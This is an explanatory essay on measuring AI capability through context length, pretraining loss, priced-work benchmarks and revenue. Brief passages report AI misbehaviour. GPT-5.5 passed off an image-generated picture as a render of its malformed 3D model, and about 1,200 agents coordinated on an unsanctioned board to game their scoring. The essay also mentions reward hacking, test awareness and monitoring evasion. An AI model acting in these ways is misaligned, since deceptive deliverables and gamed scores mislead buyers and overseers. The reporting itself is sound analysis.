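*EdgeBench* (2026), by contrast, found that a longer window still helped Claude Opus 4.8. It compared versions of the model with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks that ran for up to 12 hours. Both versions had the same files and other external storage. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve, a modest gain for five times as many tokens.

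External memory also turns a long input into a long series of steps. *Trained Agentic Context Management* splits a document among several agents, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and merges their results. The design sets no limit on document length, but errors in reading and merging the parts build up as the document grows. The system's usable length therefore depends on how reliably it carries out many small operations, much like an execution horizon, and can't be inferred from the underlying model's context window.

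The context window directly measures how much text fits in one request. GPT-6 Astra's limit of 922,000 input tokens is about 690,000 words, or 92,000 lines of code at Epoch AI's estimate of ten tokens per line. Someone who wants to ask questions about 300-page contracts needs room for about 120,000 tokens, which every model in the first table has. Whether a model's answers will be right 95% of the time depends on its effective length, and the only way to find out is to test it on similar questions about contracts of that length.

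## Prediction error in bits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They can then test the resulting base model on held-out text, which was not in the training data, and record how badly it predicts each token. They can measure this error in bits, a unit that information theory defines without reference to any benchmark or AI model.

### Loss, perplexity and compression

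At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Only the probability *p* of the token that actually comes next affects the score. The error at that position is −ln *p*, which is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token an even chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The average over all *N* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*).

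Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *L* is the loss in nats, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The errors are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which average 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

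A model's total prediction error on a text, measured in bits, is almost exactly the size to which the model can compress that text. A standard compression technique called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits to store a token to which the model assigns probability *p*, so better predictions produce smaller files. The recipient recovers the text by rerunning the same model's predictions, and therefore also needs the model, which the compressed size doesn't include.

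Dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives a number that doesn't depend on how a tokeniser splits it:

bits per byte = (*L* / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

OpenAI has published a log-perplexity of about 0.76 for one of its recent base models. Assuming natural logarithms, the convention for training loss, this is a perplexity of 2.14, or 1.10 bits per token. If a token averages four bytes, the model's prediction error is about 0.27 bits per byte, low enough to compress a megabyte of similar text to 34 kilobytes. If the logarithms are base 2, the perplexity is 1.69 and the error is 0.19 bits per byte.

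Perplexity and its logarithm always rank models in the same order, but steady progress in log-perplexity is slowing progress in perplexity. Log-perplexity falls by 0.08 both from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.76 to 0.68, while perplexity falls by 0.21 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Other scales differ much more. When log-perplexity falls from 0.82 to 0.76, perplexity falls by only 6%, but the probability the model gives to a typical 100-token passage rises 400-fold.

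### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and a basis for shared limits on AI development. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* charted the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

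Private code has an advantage over web text for measuring prediction error, because it is less likely to resemble the training data. If the held-out text does resemble that data, a change that merely helps a model memorise will look like an increase in intelligence. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote the OpenAI team behind that model, who considered the company's code their best held-out text because they knew it was not on the internet.

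Pachocki links particular abilities to particular values. The conversions below again assume natural logarithms and four bytes per token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per byte | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.36 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.33 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.27 | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
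| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.25 | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks AI could bring a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining, the stage that produces base models, as soon as 2027, and that research on monitoring AI probably won't keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

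GPT-4 largely saturated tests from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas loss still separates the newest models. However, the series of loss measurements on the same text does not go back to GPT-2. Pachocki explains that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general abilities. If a developer switches to a more suitable text, the new losses are not directly comparable with the old ones, much like scores from different versions of a composite index.

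### From bits to abilities

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities in the table would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance, and he doesn't know what models will be able to do at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He expects new abilities there because earlier reductions in loss brought them.

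The link between loss and mathematical ability is looser than it looks in the table, although the guess is reasonable. Mowshowitz points out that the two could improve together simply because everything about the models was improving. OpenAI gave the problems to finished models, which differed in their later training as well as their base models. Separating the two causes would require giving the same later training to base models with different losses.

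Averaging loss over tokens also makes abilities hard to predict. Most tokens in a program are easy, such as a closing bracket or the rest of a familiar name, and only a few depend on understanding what the program does. Suppose these few are 2% of tokens, and a model's probability for them rises from 1% to 20%. Its average loss falls by 0.02 × ln 20, or 0.06 nats. A second model could match this by raising its probability for every token by about 6%, for example from 50% to 53%. The first model has learned something important about programs, while the second may only have learned the company's formatting habits.

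Lewis compares prediction accuracy to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. Pachocki also doesn't claim that equal reductions in loss correspond to equal gains in intelligence. Some of the test text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model's average loss can go below a certain floor, whose value is unknown. He expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. The size of this effect depends on the floor's value, which determines what share of the removable error each reduction eliminates.

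| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 44% |

The step from 0.76 to 0.69 is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the floor is zero, and more than twice as large if the floor is 0.6. Loss in bits has a true zero, so it is on a ratio scale, but we need to know the floor to claim that a model has removed half of the avoidable error.

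### The bend in 2026

OpenAI's chart shows loss falling much faster in 2026 than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A reduction of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

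This acceleration reverses the usual pattern. Loss tends to fall as a power law in training compute, so if compute grows by a steady percentage, each year's reduction should be a little smaller than the last. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. Switching from log-perplexity to perplexity barely changes the result, and the later rate is still more than six times the earlier one.

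The figure of seven is less certain than the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The earlier rate also averages two very different periods. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the reduction of 0.08 between them took at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. The curve then went nearly flat. According to Mowshowitz, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The pace in 2026 is seven times the average for 2022 to 2025, but at most about two and a half times the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

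Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small.

A change of tokeniser could create an artefact. OpenAI switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that the chart isn't corrected for this. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's actual score of about 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show. Correcting for the change would make the years before 2026 look less flat and the acceleration smaller, but it would not remove a fall in loss among later models that share a tokeniser.

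Anthropic's data offer a partial check. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the loss curve for Anthropic's own models. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test texts, and an artefact of one company's code is unlikely to appear in the other's results. However, the two curves can only be compared on whether they bend. A reduction of 0.1 may be harder to achieve on one text than on another, so even the slopes are not on a common scale.

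### Comparing developers

Comparing the losses of different developers' models requires either a common tokeniser or a conversion to bits per byte. If two models each predict the same million bytes of code with a total error of 190,000 nats, but their tokenisers split the code into different numbers of tokens, their losses per token will differ even though both have a loss of about 0.27 bits per byte.

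| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Number of tokens | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity | 2.14 | 2.59 |
| Bits per byte | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Models A and B are equally good predictors, but on OpenAI's chart, model A would be in the range where mathematical breakthroughs began, and model B would be close to GPT-3.5.

Bits per byte removes this discrepancy, but not the effect of the training data. A developer that adds more code to the training data will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the models had learned from different data, Patel and Han decided that loss on one fixed text would not compare the models fairly.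 They used the combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and accepted noisier results.

They found that at a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, tiny by the standards of leading models, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the same is true at larger scales, most of the progress in pretraining has come from better data, the change that makes losses hardest to compare.

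Microsoft has published the most direct comparison between two developers so far. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, says the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, which Microsoft used with permission. The model has the same tokeniser as OpenAI's models, and Suleyman puts its result in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

This comparison avoids the tokeniser problem, but it measures only how well the two base models predict one company's code. Suleyman acknowledges that it also depended on unusual access, and he expects wider comparisons to need bits per byte and other test texts. A common text would have to stay out of every participant's training data, which gets harder to ensure as more companies handle it. An independent organisation could hold the text and run the test, but developers would then have to give it access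 to base models they normally keep private.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan's main objection is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in capability. To show this, he compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | AECI |
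|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell 14 times as much, but the AECI rose by only 10 points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

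The AECI ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, but loss ranks them in the opposite order, so no monotone transformation of either scale can make the two measures agree. The conflict between the ECI and the time horizon is shallower, because their trends agree once one of them is on a logarithmic scale.

The main cause is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers give the model tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and adjust it to make the kinds of output that earn a reward more likely. The model learns, among other things, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before this stage, so reinforcement learning can't affect the result. The almost identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI built all three on very similar base models.

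Pachocki lists the same limitation in his essay and notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, but he interprets this differently. In his account, pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. GPT-4's base model could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which is why OpenAI later trained models for it. Loss would then indicate how much latent ability there is to draw out.

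Kaplan's figures are consistent with that account, since o3 may have realised more of its base model's potential than GPT-4.5 did. But they show how little we can tell about a finished model from loss alone. If a base model with a loss of about 0.90 has a ceiling, that ceiling is at least 22 points above GPT-4o's score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one.

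The two kinds of metric also show different trends in 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models differ both in the quality of their base models and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time. The indexes reflect both factors because models can write as much as they need.

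This could hide an acceleration in base models. Suppose, hypothetically, that an index rose by 14 points in 2025, 12 from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better base models. If each contributed 7 points in 2026, the index would rise at the same rate even though the contribution from base models had more than tripled. METR offers this hypothesis only as a possible explanation. Evaluators could test it by giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have risen faster in 2026, even though the main indexes did not.

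### Limits based on loss

A safety limit requires an upper bound on what models can do, and according to Kaplan's argument, loss doesn't provide one. A loss limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would make the metric less reliable by giving developers a reason to influence it, an instance of Goodhart's law. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his point that developers could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Most benchmarks give developers a reason to make a model look better than it is, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make the base model look worse, which is usually easier. For instance, they could leave most code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage that the test doesn't cover.

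Even an honest developer would have a reason to rely on smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this potentially less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's recent system cards give lower automated misalignment scores to models built on larger base models, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that pretraining is safer because, as Kaplan notes, models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) raises another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time below a limit to find better training methods, which could lead to a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

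These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and supports sharing it. He would base limits on a combination of the ECI or a similar index of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

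An index of finished models has the opposite weakness to loss, because it measures only abilities that someone has already drawn out and that existing tests cover. Developers can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends. An AECI limit of 140 would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5, whose base model was the best predictor of the four and might have scored much higher with o3's training.

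## Market value of the work a model completes

Log-perplexity measures a base model before anyone has trained it for practical work. Evaluators can also measure finished models by giving them jobs that people pay for and adding up the prices of the jobs they complete. The total is in dollars, so a model that completes $600 of work has completed twice as much by value as one that completes $300. Whether it is also twice as capable depends on how evaluators set the prices and decide which work counts.

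### Pricing a task

The most direct price for a piece of work is the fee a client paid for it. OpenAI used such fees in SWE-Lancer, its 2025 benchmark of software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer as having more than 1,400 tasks with total payouts of $1 million, and reports that leading models at the time could not solve most of them.

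*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 240 varied freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans and web games. Freelancers supplied past work and reported what they had earned from it, or estimated a fair price for redoing it. The average project cost $633 and took 29 hours, but half cost $200 or less.

Employees are rarely paid by the task, so pricing their work requires another method. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, multiplies the estimated hours for each task by the occupation's median hourly wage. The resulting prices range from $8.53 to $32,029. Because tasks in the same occupation share one wage, their prices add no information beyond the hours.

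*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) gives a labour time and a price for 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a paper or building a spreadsheet from a picture. At least two junior workers did each task, and its labour time is the average of the two shortest valid times. People who had outsourced similar work supplied the prices for about a fifth of the tasks, and three experts estimated the rest. If the highest or lowest estimate was at least twice as far from the middle one as the other was, Zhou and colleagues dropped it. For example, estimates of 20, 25 and 60 yuan would give a price of 22.5 yuan, the average of the first two. The average task took 2.3 hours and had a price of $6.86.

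### Accepting or rejecting the result

OpenAI graded SWE-Lancer's coding jobs with automated tests. The benchmark also includes management decisions, where a model succeeds by choosing the same proposal as the original manager.

In GDPval, human experts from the relevant occupation see a request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues graded 220 of the tasks this way, with three attempts per model and three experts per attempt. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

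For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The majority verdict counts, and the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was likely anyway because nearly all the early submissions failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would also agree about 94% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence that the judgments are reliable. Mazeika and colleagues audited every accepted submission and found no wrongly rejected ones in a sample of 50.

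Zhou and colleagues wrote code to check the files. A file that won't open or can't be edited scores zero. Any other file earns points for each requirement it meets and loses points for damage, such as a broken layout. If a task has 20 points available, a file that earns 12 and loses 3 scores 45%. These checks seem stricter than a typical buyer would be. The human workers' files had to pass an expert's quality check, yet on 29% of the tasks even the best human submission scored zero.

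| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of price | Who or what decides | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | More than 1,400 | Fee paid | Automated tests, or the original manager's choice | Dollars earned |
| GDPval | 1,320 (220 in the graded subset) | Hours × median wage | Experts in the occupation | % of comparisons won or tied |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Fee reported by the freelancer | Evaluators acting as a client | % of projects completed |
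| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 | Past prices and expert estimates | Code, with partial credit | Average % score |

### Priced tasks, scores in percentages

Only SWE-Lancer's main result is in dollars. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The best model in a later update did so in about 74%. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal version with longer projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra.

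Artificial Analysis adapted the original tasks and reports Elo ratings instead. In September 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a record 1,853 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A week later, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures are not amounts of money, although every task has a price.

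The Remote Labor Index has risen quickly.

| Results published | Best system | Completion rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the first increase came from better test conditions. In 2025, an AI submission cost $2.34 on average to produce. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the result for Claude Fable 5, describes a budget of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The models also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Test conditions are less likely to explain the second increase, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in the same table.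 It also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

A completion rate can't exceed 100%, and its level depends on which jobs are in the pool. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. If they had added 60 writing projects that Manus could complete, Manus's completion rate would have been 22% instead of 2.5%. The same model can also score very differently on two pools of priced work. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

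Designers disagree about what the pool should represent. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, note that GDPval covers less than 5% of US occupations, and generated questions for all 1,016. They spent less than $1,000 producing their questions and estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000, but they concede that GDPval's are better tests of frontier models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to represent the whole economy. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark.

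### Equal numbers of jobs, unequal earnings

Evaluators calculate a model's score in money by adding up the prices of the tasks for which its work is accepted. For example, a pool of eight $100 tasks, one $1,200 task and one $8,000 task is worth $10,000 in total.

| Model | Jobs completed | Completion rate | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six $100 jobs | 60% | $600 |
| B | Five $100 jobs and the $8,000 job | 60% | $8,500 |
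| C | All except the $8,000 job | 90% | $2,000 |

Models A and B complete the same number of jobs, but B earns 14 times as much. Model C has the highest completion rate but earns less than a quarter of what B earns.

The early results of the Remote Labor Index show the same effect on a smaller scale. In these results, GPT-5 used a setup that let it operate a computer through the screen.

| Agent | Projects completed | Earnings |
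|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 2 | $858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 |

Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Grok 4 earned a third less. GPT-5 completed two projects and earned as much as Grok 4.

Dollar totals also depend heavily on a few expensive jobs. The largest project in the index cost $22,500, about 16% of the pool's total value. An agent that completed only that project would have a completion rate of 0.4% but earn 13 times as much as Manus. This makes earnings a noisy way to compare models unless the pool is very large.

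On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the order changes with the weighting. The 100 tasks represent about 232 hours of work and $686.

| | Average score (%) | Weighted by time (hours) | Weighted by price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8 | 54.5 | 144.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | **17.9** | 30.1 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | **34.7** | **106.5** |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 27.1 | 79.3 |
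| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 30.8 | 77.0 |

GLM-5.2 has the best average score, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads on both weighted scores. Although MiniMax M3 has the lowest average, it beats GLM-5.2 when tasks are weighted by hours. The gap between the top two averages is too small to mean much with 100 tasks. The right weights depend on the buyer's mix of jobs.

### The dollar as a unit of capability

Prices depend on wages as well as difficulty. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $45 an hour on GDPval, $22 on the Remote Labor Index and $3 on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. GDPval uses US wages in some of the highest-earning office occupations, while OmegaUse-OfficeVal uses prices collected in yuan for work that an intern could do. Saving an hour of human work is therefore worth about 15 times as much on GDPval as on OmegaUse-OfficeVal, even if the two tasks are equally hard.

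The price of work also depends on how scarce the skill is. If twice as many people learned to make architectural drawings, the price of a drawing would probably fall, but making one would be no easier for a machine. Price also depends on what the buyer gets. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for samples of existing work, far less than a typical client had paid to commission it. In its comparison of domains, METR found that the price of a SWE-Lancer job did not predict whether o1 could do it.

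AI itself changes prices. Mazeika and colleagues track this with a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using people).

If three projects cost $200, $300 and $500, and an AI can complete the first for $5, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $805, and autoflation is 19.5%. Once clients know this, they will stop paying $200 for the first project, and the AI's earnings at current prices would fall towards $5 even though it had lost no ability. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the original prices, as the Remote Labor Index does. The dollar values are then weights from a past market, and the total no longer shows what the work would sell for today.

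Even at the original prices, earnings overstate what a buyer saves. On GDPval's graded tasks, an expert's own work costs $361 on average, and checking a model's work costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% and a model cost of less than a dollar, the expected cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307.

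Using GPT-5 saves the buyer $54 per task, although by the dollar-weighted measure it completes an average of $141 of work per task. The buyer breaks even at a win rate of about 24%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have cost more than not using it. Improving a model's win rate from 10% to 20% saves this buyer nothing, while improving it from 30% to 40% saves $36 per task. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which experts found in about 3% of the GPT-5 submissions that had lost to a professional's.

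A dollar total also excludes jobs that are nearly finished. An agent that improves from producing corrupted files to producing an animation with one faulty scene still earns nothing. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare agents' submissions with each other, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The ratings showed steady progress while every agent still completed less than 3% of the projects. Zhou and colleagues give partial credit instead, so a presentation that scores 40% counts for 40% of its price. This overstates the work's value if the buyer has to start again, and understates it if the remaining faults take five minutes to fix. The value of unfinished work is closer to the full price minus the cost of getting someone to finish it, which none of these benchmarks measures.

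### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

Most office work takes place inside organisations, where finding out what to do can be harder than doing it. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who has to work out some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and the order of the conversations matters because there is a deadline.

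Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty, as opposed to the technical difficulty of a task whose goal, inputs and permissions are settled in advance. The two can vary independently. For example, solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally easy. Benchmark designers usually settle the goal, inputs and permissions in advance, because a test involving other people is hard to repeat fairly. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) are presented as including any of six organisational features, such as divided authority or conflicting interests.

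The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on teamwork or contact with the client, and it gives each model a complete brief. The freelancer's fee probably also covered some time spent on messages, misunderstandings and revisions. A model can therefore be credited with the whole fee for doing only the part of the job that can be specified and delivered as files.

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. This is some evidence that missing context makes work harder for models, but it covers only one kind of organisational difficulty. Barres and colleagues counted features in benchmark descriptions, which can't show how much difficulty the other kinds add. Some kinds may be less difficult for AI than for people. Barres and colleagues also describe an incident in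 July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring.

### The case for buyers' acceptance

Despite these faults, a buyer's verdict is closer than a test score to what most people want to know. In October 2025, models did well on hard tests of knowledge and reasoning but could complete almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The second result would have been more useful to a client planning to replace a freelancer. If a client's projects resemble those in the index, Claude Fable 5.2 will now produce acceptable work on about two in five, whereas a composite score of 150 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' scores.

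A holistic verdict can also catch faults that a fixed list of criteria would miss. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still look unprofessional. In the 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and an attractive picture supposedly made from it. GPT-5.5 had actually made the picture with an image generator, and the deception is obvious to anyone who opens the model.

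Automated judges are less reliable than people at deciding whether a model's work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could be used to rank models, but its acceptance rates were too high to measure how much work AI can do.

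The human evaluators only stand in for buyers, however. They spend about 11 minutes on a project in the Remote Labor Index and no money of their own. Their verdicts also depend heavily on the standard they apply. On GDPval, other experts judged nearly half of the GPT-5 work that lost to a professional's to be acceptable, and a client in a hurry might well have paid for it. Real purchases would show what buyers accept, and those appear in AI companies' revenue.

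## Revenue, productivity and national output

People treat three economic measures as evidence of AI capability: AI companies' revenue, productivity (output per hour of work), and gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces, or GDP). A model's capability affects all three only through a chain of steps, and other factors influence the figures at each step.

| Step | What else moves the number |
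|---|---|
| From capability to product | The price and the software around the model |
| From product to adoption | Privacy rules, access to company systems, habit |
| From adoption to changed work | Which tasks people choose once some become cheap |
| From changed work to output | Slower stages of the same process, such as review |
| From output to measured output | Prices, imports and use that nobody pays for |

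Lewis suggests that o3 or Claude Opus 4.1 may already have been good enough to change how programmers work, but that the change came later because products and habits took time to catch up. Adoption lags in other occupations too. Wan and colleagues used simulated workers to estimate which tasks a chatbot would save substantial time on, and found that people make little use of Claude for 79% of them. Apart from limits such as physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and companies' proprietary systems. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow.

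In two studies of software development, AI agents increased the amount of code more than the amount of finished work. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that write code alongside the developer raised the number of lines by 741%, but proposed changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 companies, where agents raised the amount of code by 30% but did not significantly change the number of planned tasks finished. Proposed changes also took 49% longer to get through review and into the product.

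METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, to estimate how much more valuable a researcher's work becomes when AI multiplies the amount of code by eight. In this formula, value is proportional to code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*), where *a* is the importance of code. If *a* is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the value.

### Revenue

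Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales projected over a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. By September, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year.

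These revenues are large, but they differ from both the value users receive and the money they save. Suppose a customer would pay up to $500 to have a contract checked, and a paralegal would charge $300. An AI service charges $5, and a lawyer's time to verify the result costs $45. The AI company earns $5 in revenue, while the customer saves $250 compared with hiring the paralegal and is $450 better off than with no check at all. If a competitor then forces the price down to $1, the AI company's revenue falls by 80%, although the model does the same work and the customer saves $4 more.

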